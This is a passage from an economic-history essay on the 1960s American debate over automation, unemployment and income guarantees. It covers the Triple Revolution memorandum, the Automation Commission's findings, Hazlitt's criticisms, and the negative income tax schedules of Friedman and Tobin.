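According to *The Triple Revolution*, a notice in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, Theobald, Gerard Piel and W. H. Ferry prepared the memorandum. Piel published *Scientific American*, and Ferry was a vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, which ran a study centre in Santa Barbara. The letter to Johnson carried 26 names, and the printed edition had about 35. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, the union president Ralph Helstein and Bayard Rustin, who had organized the 1963 March on Washington. Two of the signatories were editors of *Dissent*. Few were economists, and the best known of these, Gunnar Myrdal, added that he was in "broad agreement" with the statement, "though not entirely so".

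Lee White, a counsel to the president, replied politely on 6 April. He pointed to the administration's war on poverty and to its request that Congress set up a commission on technological change, which became the Automation Commission. The press paid more attention. Cunningham counted over 500 newspapers and magazines that discussed the document within about a year, many of them with scorn. The *New York Herald Tribune* headed its editorial "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", and the *Wall Street Journal* chose "Program For A Frightening Future". Ferry complained that readers thought the signers wanted a nation of beer drinkers and television watchers living on government cheques. Martin Luther King Jr. spoke of a "triple revolution" in a sermon in Washington in 1968, four days before his death.

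Cunningham's verdict was less hostile than the headlines. He saw no widespread permanent unemployment that would require a guaranteed income, but he thought it might help people who were both poor and unemployable better than the existing mix of welfare programmes. He added that Ferry had noticed the committee could have cited Friedman's negative income tax in its support. The committee's remedy could therefore appeal to a conservative who completely rejected its forecast. Others accepted much of the forecast but wanted a different remedy.

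### Kelso's answer: buy the machines

Louis Kelso, a San Francisco lawyer, thought that people who lost their wages to machines should own the machines. He and the philosopher Mortimer Adler had proposed a scheme in *The New Capitalists*, and LIFE (1964) recommended it in an August editorial as the capitalist alternative to "instant socialism". A public body, the Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation, would insure bank loans that people took out to buy newly issued shares, much as the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages. The dividends would pay off the loans and then provide an income that did not depend on a job.

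If a worker borrows $10,000 at 5 percent interest to buy shares that pay 10 percent a year, the $1,000 dividend covers $500 of interest in the first year and repays $500 of the loan. As the debt shrinks, more of each dividend goes to repayment. After about 14 years the worker owns the shares outright and keeps the full $1,000 as income. A family of four would need $34,000 of shares to match the $3,400 a year that Theobald would have guaranteed it, almost five years' income for an average household at the time.

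If income shifts from labour to capital, Kelso's scheme has a funding advantage over a guaranteed income, because shareholders receive the income directly and no legislature has to tax it back each year. The scheme is much weaker for someone who has just lost a job. A worker who took out the loan in 1964 would have waited until about 1978 for the full dividend. If the shares paid 4 percent, the dividend would not cover the interest, and either the worker or the public insurer would bear the loss. The worker's income would also depend on how well particular companies did.

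LIFE's editors compared the idea to the Homestead Acts, which had given out land when land was the chief form of capital. They called the problem academic for the time being, citing a business forecast that unemployment in 1980 would be no worse than in 1964, partly because of shorter hours and earlier retirement. Their remedy was closer to government control than they implied, since they wanted tax and other policies to bring about "a massive redistribution" of company shares.

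### The reply from the left

Some critics on the left suspected that the guaranteed income was a dole to keep the poor quiet. *Beyond Automation* (1964), by George and Louise Crowley, took up that worry in the Marxist journal *Monthly Review* while accepting nearly everything the committee had written about machines. A much later article of the same title in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* describes the Crowleys as Seattle radicals. They reduced the committee's case to a paradox: people can consume only if they have jobs, but productivity rises by eliminating jobs. The Crowleys believed that capitalism could not resolve this paradox while wages remained the means of distribution.

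Some of their evidence was loose. They claimed that a government tax computer did the work of half a million people for less than 25 cents per person per year. The tax service had never employed anything close to half a million clerks, so the figure measures the computer's calculating speed rather than job losses.

They sided with Theobald and Boggs against the rest of the committee on the remedy. They argued that public works and shorter hours would only delay the change, and might speed up automation by making labour more expensive. "It is not jobs that are needed for the transition, but income," they wrote. They also thought capitalism could survive paying such an income, and that its intelligent defenders might welcome a way to soften the shock for millions of displaced workers.

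That concession changes their argument. If everyone had an adequate income as a right, consumption would no longer depend on employment, and the economic paradox would be solved with the owners still in place. The Crowleys' remaining objection was about power. They expected planning agencies to serve the people who already controlled industry, despite the committee's hopes for democratic control, and they feared that owners would use the surplus to buy a contented and manageable population. They also rejected socialism, because a workers' state makes little sense once there are hardly any workers. Asking "Who owns the air?", they looked forward to an anarchist society in which automated production would need no owner.

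They put their hopes in the long-term unemployed, not the working class, to bring that society about, because workers had an interest in keeping their labour valuable and the unemployed had no such stake in the existing system. But people without jobs cannot strike, and the Crowleys observed that employers no longer needed them even as strikebreakers.

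## The Automation Commission and the critics of the cybernation argument, 1964 to 1966

Most economists who answered Robert Theobald agreed that too many Americans were out of work, but they did not blame computers. Unemployment had been about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It settled at a higher level after each later recession, and in early 1964 it was still 5.4 percent. Some economists, known as structuralists, thought the jobless had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places for the jobs that new technology created. Others thought households, firms and governments were not spending enough to keep everyone employed.

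The case for an income without work depends partly on whether too little spending or a lack of skills kept people unemployed. A tax cut or a larger public budget would bring the jobs back if spending was too low. If workers lacked skills, extra spending would push up prices before it helped a redundant miner, and people who could not be retrained might need an income instead.

### Skills or spending

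Ben Seligman, research director of the retail clerks' union, made the structuralist case in Commentary magazine in 1964. He wrote that national output had grown by as much as 6 percent in a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Car makers, steelworks and food processors could meet normal growth in sales with fewer workers. Congress had just passed a tax cut that was supposed to add $30 billion to demand, and Seligman compared such measures to lighting a match to Antarctica. He had little more faith in training. The main federal programme trained 27,500 unemployed people in 1963, but only 17,000 of them were able to use what they had learned.

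Seligman also gave the source of the Triple Revolution memorandum's claim that private industry had created only about 200,000 of 4.3 million new jobs. It came from a table in the government's 1964 Manpower Report. The table set aside government jobs, work on government contracts, jobs at non-profit institutions and part-time jobs, which left 5 percent of the new jobs as full-time private hiring. Subtracting that many kinds of job would make private hiring look weak in almost any economy.

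Daniel Bell, a sociologist at Columbia University, answered the structuralists in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, drawing on lectures by the MIT economist Robert Solow. If technology was leaving particular groups of workers without jobs, unemployment should have become more concentrated in certain regions, industries and occupations, and Solow found no such change over the 1950s. Bell also doubted that computers had spread far enough to cause the unemployment. The Labor Department had studied 36 large industries and thought that only 14 could use computers to control production, and eight of those were already highly mechanized. In ten federal agencies with 1.3 million employees, computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years, and no more than 2 percent of those had lost their jobs. Bell attributed the small number of job losses to the government's growth. He thought any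 industry could keep its workers if its output grew as fast as its productivity.

Bell noticed that the structuralists had little in common politically. Conservative writers and Federal Reserve officials liked the structuralist theory because it gave them a reason to oppose budget deficits. Theobald, Seligman and others on the left took it as proof that ordinary economic policy could no longer work.

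### The Commission's mandate and members

Senator Jacob Javits proposed a presidential commission on automation in July 1963. His resolution appears in the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing on several rival bills. Congress settled on one in August 1964 and created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Congress asked the commission to assess how technology would affect jobs over the next ten years, find unmet needs that new technology could serve, and recommend ways to share the costs of change with displaced workers. The commission issued its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

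Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. Its members included Solow, Bell, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, two other union leaders, and Whitney Young of the National Urban League. Watson joined in 1965 after another member died, and dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

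Some Commission members had already made up their minds about automation. Solow had discussed it in a 1962 article, "Problems That Don't Worry Me", which MIT's Technology Review excerpted as *52 Years Ago* (2014). Bell published his essay while the Commission was still meeting.

### How fast demand must grow

The Commission explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. When output per hour rises, fewer people can make the same goods, and when the labour force grows, more people want jobs. Output has to grow enough to cover both, less any fall in average working hours:

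required growth of output ≈ growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − yearly fall in average hours

The Commission expected output per hour in the whole economy to rise by about 2.8 percent a year in the coming years, and the labour force by about 1.9 percent. If 100 people are all employed, a year later about 97 workers can produce the same output and nearly 102 people want jobs, so four or five will be unemployed if output doesn't grow. Output must grow by about 4.7 percent a year to employ everyone at unchanged hours, or by about 4.4 percent if hours keep shrinking by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. The Commission put the required growth at more than 4 percent and warned that the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

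The structuralists used much the same arithmetic. Seligman and Bell estimated that the country needed about 2 million new jobs a year to offset rising productivity and another 1.5 million for new workers. The memorandum called for growth of roughly 5 percent, which was also close to the Commission's figure. The dispute was about whether a government could achieve that much growth and whether the unemployed could do the resulting jobs.

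The record since 1953 supports the Commission. Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, while labour force growth rose to 1.5 percent a year, and unemployment increased. From 1960 to 1965 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the earlier rise in unemployment. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that productivity would have grown no faster in a busier economy. But even three times as much extra growth would have required output to grow by only 3.6 percent a year.

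### The verdict on job loss

The Commission rejected the view that the United States faced "a glut of productivity" that would make paid jobs obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the decades before, but much of the difference came from farming, without which the postwar rate was 2.5 percent. The Commission considered this a substantial increase but found no sharp break with the past, and it expected none in the next ten years. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and argued that machines help determine who loses a job and where, while total spending determines how many people are unemployed and for how long.

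The Commission's best evidence against the structuralists came from the expansion that followed the tax cut. It pictured the labour market as a queue in which employers hire from the front, often using schooling as a rough way to rank applicants, and reach further back as spending rises. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high-school graduates, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. Seligman had expected extra demand to bypass the least skilled.

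Individual workers could still do badly. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964. The Commission acknowledged that too many of those who left, with little schooling and often facing racial discrimination, became poor in the cities instead.

The employment forecast was weaker evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. But the Commission had told the Bureau to assume that demand would not falter again, and the projection was based on 3 percent unemployment. It could therefore show which occupations might grow, but not whether there would be enough work. About 86 million people had jobs in 1975, despite a severe recession.

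### The income floor

The Commission thought that most workers would find jobs if the government kept total spending in the economy high enough. For the people employers were least likely to hire, it wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public jobs. But full employment would not help people who could not work or should not have to, including the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received any public assistance.

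The Commission wanted an income floor because people were poor. Automation mattered to this argument only because rising productivity had made it affordable to give everyone a decent standard of living. The Commission wrote that its concern was "for economic progress, not fear of technological change". It accepted a version of the funding premise but rejected the job-loss premise for the coming decade.

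The Commission worded its proposal for an income floor more boldly in its summary than in its chapter on income. In the summary, it recommended "that economic security be guaranteed by a floor under family income". The floor would combine better wage-related benefits, such as unemployment insurance, with a broader system of income maintenance for families who could not provide for themselves. In the chapter, the Commission went no further than asking Congress to look seriously at a negative income tax, which it also called a "minimum income allowance". If Congress found such a scheme feasible, the Commission wanted it introduced in stages, with the aim of eventually replacing means-tested public assistance. The journalist Henry Hazlitt wrote in July 1966 that the Commission had recommended "guaranteed incomes for all". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) describes the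 Commission's recommendations in general as fairly extreme by contemporary standards.

The Commission named no amount. It mentioned plans by Milton Friedman, Robert Lampman and James Tobin, and costs from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. For $2 billion, the government could pay 14 percent of unused exemptions and deductions to families too poor to owe income tax. A family with no income and $3,000 of unused exemptions would then get $420 a year, far too little to live on. The Commission's proposal was therefore a negative income tax for families, not the basic income that Hazlitt's "for all" suggests, and it asked Congress to study the idea before adopting it.

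The Commission also had aims that it could not meet all at once. It wanted to close the gap between a family's income and an explicit minimum, to withdraw only part of each extra dollar earned, and preferably not to pay families above the poverty line. Suppose the minimum is the 1964 poverty line for a family of four, $3,130, and the withdrawal rate is 50 percent. Families would receive payments until they earned $6,260. To end payments at the poverty line, Congress would have to cut the minimum to $1,565 or raise the withdrawal rate to 100 percent.

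Reuther, the other two union leaders and Young supported the allowance but did not want poor families to wait for it. They asked for federal minimum standards for existing welfare payments in the meantime.

### Hazlitt's "Income Without Work"

In *Income Without Work* (1966), published by the free-market foundation FEE, Hazlitt mainly criticized *The Guaranteed Income*, a collection of essays edited by Theobald. He made three arguments against the claim that automation required a guaranteed income.

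Hazlitt first argued that the jobs had not disappeared. He said that total employment had reached a new record in nearly every one of the past twenty years, and that unemployment had averaged slightly less than 5 percent without rising. But in a growing country, employment can reach a record while unemployment also rises. Employment had risen in every year since 1947 except the recession years of 1949, 1954 and 1958, yet the Commission found that unemployment had gone up in six of the past twelve years. Hazlitt's twenty-year average also hid the rise in unemployment after 1953. The recent fall in unemployment was better evidence for his case. Theobald had said that no conceivable rate of growth would prevent rising unemployment among vulnerable workers, but by July 1966 the overall rate was below 4 percent. Hazlitt also cited William Vogt, who wrote in Theobald's own book that millions of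 service jobs were unfilled.

Other critics pointed to earlier predictions that had failed. In a 1965 lecture excerpted in Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, the speaker recalled a mathematician's 1949 forecast that automation would bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair". Civilian employment rose from 59 million to 63 million over the next six years.

Hazlitt's second argument was that people could share a shrinking amount of work. If the country could produce everything it wanted in half the time, he argued, everyone could work only in the mornings, rather than half the people working forty hours a week to support the other half. Average working hours had already fallen from 2,662 a year in 1909 to 1,999 in 1964. Robert Cunningham estimated in Modern Age that American workers had taken roughly 40 percent of their productivity gains as shorter hours and 60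 percent as higher pay.

Like Keynes with his fifteen-hour week, Hazlitt did not say how hourly pay would rise to make up for the shorter hours. He also did not explain who would arrange the sharing of work, or how a displaced labourer without training could supervise an automated plant every other morning. Cunningham thought that a compulsory cut in hours without a cut in weekly wages would itself cause unemployment. President Johnson asked the Commission to consider the length of the working week, but after long debate its members reported that they could not agree on anything useful.

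Hazlitt's third argument was that nobody can separate income from production, because real income consists of goods and services that somebody has to produce. A government can give Paul an income without a job only by taking part of Peter's income. Theobald did not deny that people can consume only what the economy produces, but he claimed that machines would do most of the producing. The income to be taxed would then belong mainly to the machines' owners, and Peter's labour would matter much less. Hazlitt assumed that production requires jobs, which was the point in dispute.

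That assumption was reasonable for 1966. Rousseas (1965), an economist writing in the left-wing *Partisan Review*, noted that labour's share of output had been stable and, if anything, had recently risen slightly. He also thought a guaranteed income was the wrong solution, because new machines caused serious problems only when the economy was below full employment. Since most income still came from work, a large guaranteed income would have had to draw heavily on wages.

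Hazlitt's argument about incentives was stronger. He imagined a married man with two children who earned $2,500 from unpleasant odd jobs. The government would add $630 to bring him up to the $3,130 poverty line, and he would soon realize that he could get the same total by quitting. Theobald's own plan was only a little better, since its 90 percent withdrawal rate would have left the same family just $250 ahead for a year of work.

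### Critics who thought the Commission too calm

Five members of the Commission, including Reuther and Young, complained that its report lacked a tone of urgency. They did not dispute the economics and agreed that the problems of the next decade were solvable, but they wrote that the obstacles were "essentially political".

The economist Robert Heilbroner worried about the longer term. In 1963 he had mocked Theobald's guaranteed income as a "Magic Rejuvenation Pill", as a reader reminded him in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He then signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. In an essay quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, he argued that machines were taking over so many kinds of task that human labour was being "gradually rendered redundant".

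In March 1966 Heilbroner praised the Commission's report, but in the same review he disagreed with Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who was also optimistic about the long run. Simon had predicted that, with 3 percent growth, the average family would have $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. In a passage reproduced in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), Heilbroner extended that growth to $224,000 a century later and found it hard to believe that people would go on wanting more. If demand has a ceiling, the Commission's remedy eventually fails, because spending can no longer grow fast enough to offset rising productivity.

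Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that people with a little advance warning could think of reasonable ways to spend $112,000. He argued that economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment. Average family income in 2006 turned out to be roughly half of Simon's prediction after adjusting for inflation.

In December 1966, a reviewer of the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books criticized its method on different grounds, using an analogy to horses. The American horse population grew until 1910, when it reached about 20 million, while horses' diets improved and their working hours fell. A commission on horse employment in 1907 could have projected these trends and recommended more public spending to keep every horse busy. Then cars, trucks and tractors did the same work more cheaply, and no budget deficit could have kept the horses employed.

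The comparison with horses exposes a weakness in the Commission's reasoning, because past productivity trends cannot show whether a machine is coming that will replace most of what a worker can do. But it is no evidence that such machines were on the way in 1966, and people can move between far more kinds of work than horses can. The reviewer argued that a horse with stocks and bonds would have prospered, so the important question was how national income would be divided between workers and owners of capital. In the reviewer's view, a negative income tax, "if taken seriously", could by itself make up for any loss to labour. The reviewer also complained that the Commission had not asked how a government could keep unemployment low without causing wages and prices to rise.

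### What happened between 1964 and 1969

Unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 percent in 1964 to 4.5 percent in 1965, 3.8 percent in 1966 and 1967, 3.6 percent in 1968 and 3.5 percent in 1969. Theobald had attributed the start of this decline mainly to people no longer looking for work, but the labour force grew by about 7.6 million over the five years and employment by about 8.6 million. Non-white unemployment fell from nearly 10 percent to 6.4 percent but remained about twice the white rate.

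Productivity did not accelerate as the memorandum had predicted. Output per hour in non-farm business rose by roughly 2.5 percent a year, more slowly than in the early 1960s, and barely rose in 1969. The Commission's arithmetic proved largely accurate. Output per worker rose by about 2.3 percent a year and the labour force by 2 percent, so output had to grow by about 4.4 percent to keep unemployment steady. Output grew by about 4.8 percent, and unemployment fell.

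The extra demand came from both tax cuts and the Vietnam War. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent in early 1964 to 4.4 percent in July 1965, when Johnson announced a large increase in troops, so more than half of the eventual decline came before the main military build-up. The armed forces then helped to reduce unemployment further by growing by about 800,000 members between 1964 and 1969. If all of these extra servicemen had otherwise been unemployed civilians, the 1969 rate would have been about 4.5 percent, still lower than in 1964. However, this calculation leaves out the workers who made weapons and supplies.

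Whether the government bought helicopters or houses matters little to the job-loss premise. Either way, employers hired people whom the structuralists had thought unemployable, and computers did not prevent it. Bell had anticipated the test in 1965, when he quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed there would still be unemployment during another Korean War.

The war matters much more to the Commission's claim that good policy could keep unemployment low in peacetime. Consumer price inflation rose from less than 2 percent in 1965 to more than 5 percent in 1969, the danger the December 1966 reviewer had raised. The government then tightened its policies as the war wound down, and unemployment climbed to 5.9 percent in 1971. Weaker demand explains that rise, so it does not support Theobald's forecast for the 1960s. Heilbroner's question was about machines that might one day do the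 new jobs as well as the old ones, and five years of full employment with 1960s computers could not settle it.

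## Friedman and Tobin: an income floor argued from poverty, 1962 to 1968

The negative income tax that the Automation Commission asked Congress to study in 1966 had two leading advocates, who both proposed it as a response to poverty rather than automation. Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago wanted to help the poor with as little government as possible. James Tobin of Yale, a Keynesian who had advised President Kennedy, wanted to replace a welfare system that he thought kept people poor. Both men designed their plans on the expectation that recipients would keep earning what they could.

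### From the Treasury to *Capitalism and Freedom*

Friedman's negative income tax began as a correction to the ordinary income tax. He worked in the Treasury's tax research division from 1941 to 1943, and Coleman (2022), in *Getting Tough or Rolling Back the State?*, traces the proposal to his interest in people whose earnings rose and fell. A family taxed at 14 percent on income above $3,000 owes nothing if it earns $3,000 in each of two years. If it earns $6,000 in the first year and nothing in the second, it owes $420 on the same total, because it had no income to set against its second exemption. A negative tax at the same rate would give the $420 back. Friedman at first meant such payments only for people who worked, according to Zamora Vargas, but by the late 1940s he saw them as an alternative to welfare programmes and extended them to everyone below the threshold.

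By the end of the 1930s, Friedman already preferred giving people cash to giving them goods. He had helped the government measure what families consumed earlier that decade. In an unpublished 1939 paper, he argued that nutritional science could help set a minimum income, but that people should decide for themselves how to spend it.

Friedman presented the plan in 1947 at the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market intellectuals, and most of them disliked it. Friedrich Hayek feared that it would create a "freedom not to work" and suggested that people who needed help should join a labour service run on "semi-military" lines. Two British economists, Stanley Dennison and John Jewkes, pointed out that the plan did not fix the size of the payment, so voters could keep raising it. Friedman also mentioned that the payments would have "anti-cyclical effects", since they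 would grow in a slump as incomes fell. This was the closest he came to the purchasing-power argument, but he was referring to the ordinary business cycle. He emphasised the effect less as he moved away from Keynesian economics.

Friedman believed in small government, so he still had to explain why the state should relieve poverty at all. In a 1956 lecture he argued that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited when it was relieved, whoever paid. By this reasoning, each person has a reason to leave the giving to others, so private charity falls short of what people would be willing to give if everyone gave. He thought this could justify using taxes to put a floor under incomes.

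The plan reached a wider public in *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962. In *Milton Friedman, the Negative Income Tax, and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare*, Moffitt (2003) calls the chapter on the plan "remarkably brief" and finds four advantages in it besides the incentive to work: the payment depends only on income, it comes as cash, the plan could replace a "rag bag" of programmes, and it could cost less than they did.

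In Coleman's account, interest in a guaranteed income grew in the 1960s for reasons unrelated to Friedman's work, among them a belief that economic growth would not cure structural unemployment, new attention to poverty, and riots in the cities. In January 1966 Friedman wrote that he was "astounded" by the response to his idea. The fears that Robert Theobald and the structuralists had raised thus helped Friedman's proposal gain an audience, although the proposal did not depend on them.

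### The two schedules

Friedman set out his figures in a paper for a US Chamber of Commerce symposium in December 1966. He started from the income a family could receive before it owed income tax, $3,000 for a family of four. If the family's income was lower, the government would pay half the difference. A family with no income would receive $1,500, and one that earned $2,000 would receive $500. Payments would stop at $3,000, where income tax began at a rate of 14 percent.

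In this formula one percentage sets both the guarantee level and the withdrawal rate. Filling half the gap gives a guarantee of $1,500, half of $3,000, and the family loses 50 cents of its payment for each dollar it earns. Filling three-quarters of the gap would raise the guarantee to $2,250, but the family would then lose 75 cents on the dollar. Peel reports that Friedman thought 50 percent was the highest feasible rate. The other way to raise the guarantee was to raise the tax exemptions, which Friedman considered much too low.

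Tobin set the allowance and the reduction rate separately. In the summer 1966 issue of *The Public Interest*, he illustrated his plan with an allowance of $400 a head, reduced by one-third of whatever the family earned. A family of five would be guaranteed $2,000 and would break even at an income of $6,000. The table compares that family's total income under Friedman's plan, Tobin's plan, and Theobald's Basic Economic Security with its later, higher allowances.

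| Family of five | Friedman | Tobin | Theobald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal rate | 50% | 33⅓% | 90% |
| Total income with no earnings | $1,850 | $2,000 | $4,050 |
| Total income with $1,000 earned | $2,350 | $2,667 | $4,150 |
| Total income with $3,000 earned | $3,350 | $4,000 | $4,350 |
| Total income with $4,000 earned | $3,958 | $4,667 | $4,450 |
| Break-even income | $3,700 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

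Friedman and Tobin offered nearly the same amount to a family of five with no earnings, though Tobin's plan paid $150 more. If the family earned $3,000, Tobin's plan was worth $650 more. At $4,000, the family would owe $42 in tax under Friedman's plan but still receive $667 under Tobin's.

Tobin's higher break-even income created a problem where the allowance ended. Under the tax law of the time, a family of five with $6,000 owed $338. If the ordinary tax had applied as soon as the allowance ended, earning one dollar more than $6,000 would have cost the family $338. Tobin therefore let families keep paying one-third of each dollar above the break-even point until the ordinary tax was lower, at an income of just under $8,000. Friedman's plan avoided this problem because its payments ended where income tax began.

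Tobin's smoother scheme would have cost more, an estimated $14 billion a year against $7 billion to $9 billion for Friedman's. About $3.2 billion of the $14 billion would have gone to families who were not poor. Tobin expected to recover a large part of the $5 billion or more that governments spent on public assistance. He also thought $400 a head was too little to live on, and that a programme generous enough for families to pay market rents and buy medical insurance might cost $25 billion.

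### Liberty for one, the failures of welfare for the other

Friedman expected his plan to shrink the government. He hoped it would eventually replace relief, public housing, urban renewal, farm price supports, and old-age and unemployment insurance. He objected that such programmes helped many people who were not poor and sometimes hurt the poor. A price support, for example, helps farmers in proportion to what they sell and raises food prices for everyone else. Cash payments do not interfere with prices and go to people because they are poor, whatever their age or occupation. Friedman left special cases of hardship to private charity.

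Friedman also objected to the control that welfare officials had over recipients. He wanted no rules about behaviour, work, age or family life, and so no inspectors checking whether a mother on welfare had a man in the house. For the same reason, he wanted Washington to run the scheme through the tax service. He generally preferred states to compete with one another, but he believed a single, simple federal scheme would still leave the government with less to do.

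Tobin began with the failings of public assistance, which he said missed many of the needy, gave too little to the rest, and discouraged them from earning. In a 1967 article, he and his colleagues described the administration of public assistance as "largely a matter of policing the behavior of the poor". They wanted one national measure of need, based on family size and resources, to replace the varying judgments of states and caseworkers.

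Tobin's plan would have kept much more of the welfare state. He wanted to keep social insurance and extend its minimum benefits to all old people. He hoped cash would one day replace public housing and medical aid, but thought the government would still have to help ensure a supply of housing and medical care. He also saw a moral case for his plan in what he called "the new sense of human equality" that the civil rights movement had brought to the country.

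### What they said about jobs and machines

Neither Friedman nor Tobin based his published case on job losses from automation. Coleman writes that Friedman meant his plan to work with the market, not to solve technological unemployment. Friedman did say a good deal about unemployment, but he blamed the minimum wage, which he argued priced unskilled people out of work. He thought it better for them to earn what little they could and have the government add to it. In 1966 he published a pamphlet on the minimum wage with Yale Brozen, whose estimate of the cost of automating American industry had been used to argue against the Triple Revolution memorandum.

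Tobin divided remedies for poverty into two kinds. A "structural" approach, such as the training programmes of the war on poverty, would build up people's capacity to earn a decent income. A "distributive" approach would give every family a decent standard of living whatever it could earn. He wanted both at once. Training makes sense only if there are jobs to train for, and he wanted to fill the gap between what people could earn and what they needed.

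These statements are about the poverty of the 1960s and commit neither man to a forecast of what computers would eventually do. Because the case for the negative income tax rested on poverty, it survived the fall in unemployment after 1964 that so damaged Theobald's argument. Peel notes that many poor people already worked full time in badly paid jobs, so full employment would not have helped them much.

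### Why the withdrawal rates differed

A family of five earning $3,000 would be $2,000 better off than one with no earnings under Tobin's plan, $1,500 better off under Friedman's, and $300 better off under Theobald's. Much of the difference comes from their different beliefs about jobs. Theobald expected few openings, so he saw little use in an incentive to work. Friedman and Tobin thought recipients could find at least some work, so a high withdrawal rate would have deprived the economy of their labour and the recipients of a chance to improve their own lives.

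Theobald's forecast also made a larger guarantee look affordable. He guaranteed a family of five $4,050, about twice what the other two men offered, yet his payments still ended at $4,500. At Tobin's withdrawal rate of one-third, payments would have continued until the family earned $12,150, at a time when the median American family had about $6,600. Combining a high guarantee with a low withdrawal rate requires payments to most of the population and higher taxes to fund them. Theobald could avoid that because he was willing to give up the incentive to work. If he was wrong about jobs, the cost of his plan would have risen as people stopped working.

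The forecast does not fully explain the withdrawal rates, however. Edward Schwartz, who proposed a guaranteed income in 1964, was not concerned with cybernation, yet his first plan withdrew between 60 and 75 cents of each dollar earned. He wanted to guarantee a family of four $3,000, enough for a decent life. For reasons of economy and simple administration, he thought a work incentive undesirable unless experience proved otherwise. He later changed to a flat 50 percent. Friedman and Tobin did not disagree about whether jobs would last. Their rates differed partly because Tobin would accept a higher cost, and he too used 50 percent when he wanted a larger guarantee. The 1967 article's high schedule guaranteed a family of four $2,600, about five-sixths of the poverty line, and withdrew half of its earnings. Its low schedule guaranteed $1,600 and withdrew a third.

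Keeping withdrawal rates low meant offering less to people who could not work at all. Peel reproduces a comparison by the economist George Hildebrand, who found that public assistance averaged $1,105 a year for a blind person and $1,012 for a disabled one. Tobin's illustrative plan would have given either $400, and Friedman's between $450 and $800. Families with dependent children received an average of $420 a head, slightly more than either plan offered them. Hildebrand concluded that a negative income tax on this scale could only supplement public assistance, which would undo the savings Friedman expected. His averages do not show that some states paid far less and that many poor people received nothing.

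A low withdrawal rate may also fail to increase work overall, because the extra families it brings into the scheme may work less. Under Tobin's plan, a family of five earning $5,000 would receive $333 from the government instead of paying $185 in tax, but it would keep only 67 cents of its next dollar instead of 85. With more money and less to gain from each extra hour, its members might well work less.

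Moffitt shows how much this matters with simulations of weekly hours among single mothers in 1976, using guarantees set at three-quarters of the poverty line. If the mothers respond weakly to incentives, they work an average of 2.2 fewer hours a week under a 100 percent withdrawal rate and 0.7 fewer under a 50 percent rate. If they respond strongly, the reductions are 4.6 hours at 100 percent, 5.0 at 75 percent and 4.3 at 50 percent. Friedman and his contemporaries knew that lower rates would make more families eligible, but, as Moffitt points out, they treated this as a matter of cost. Friedman's claim was more modest than some later versions. He granted that any measure to relieve poverty weakens the incentive to work, and argued that his would weaken it less than a plan that filled the whole gap.

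### Hazlitt against the negative income tax

The journalist Henry Hazlitt had attacked Theobald's plan by denying that machines were destroying jobs. As Peel observed at the time, that argument did not work against the negative income tax, because its advocates had not claimed any such job losses. Hazlitt, who had briefly been sympathetic to a similar proposal in the 1930s, therefore needed different objections to Friedman and Tobin. He made them at the 1966 symposium, where he, Friedman, Tobin and Theobald all spoke, and he kept making them for years. Friedman told a colleague in 1967 that Hazlitt "has been after me hard and heavy".

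Hazlitt doubted that the new payments would replace the old ones. In a July 1966 essay published by FEE, he recalled that supporters of unemployment insurance and social security had promised in the 1930s that these would remove the need for relief. Instead, spending on public assistance grew from $657 million in 1936 to $4.7 billion in 1963. Even after adjusting for inflation and population growth, it roughly doubled. Friedman answered that a negative income tax would be worth having even if it replaced only Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main programme for poor mothers, provided recipients could keep at least half of what they earned.

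Hazlitt also argued that the Automation Commission's aims conflicted, because a scheme that lets recipients keep part of their earnings must either guarantee less than the poverty line or pay families who are not poor. Friedman accepted this trade-off when he chose a low guarantee.

Hazlitt then predicted that voters would not let the guarantee stay low. Families just above the limit would resent their neighbours' payments and demand their own, until the government was sending cheques to everyone, "including the Hazlitts, the Friedmans, the Gettys and the Rockefellers". Payments to everyone are a basic income, and taxes can recover the money from the rich, so the real danger was that the guarantee would keep rising. Dennison and Jewkes had raised the same worry in 1947. Friedman replied that a single cash payment lets taxpayers see exactly what they are spending, which makes it harder to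 increase than a collection of programmes with separate budgets and lobbies.

Some of the administrative objections applied to only one version of the plan. Hazlitt argued that applicants would report last year's income, which is a poor guide to this year's need, but Tobin's plan relied on advance declarations of income. Critics of that method replied that the poor have the least predictable incomes and would often guess wrong. Tobin was not much troubled by people who guessed too low and received too much, because the overpayment would act as short-term credit, which he thought would help poor families.

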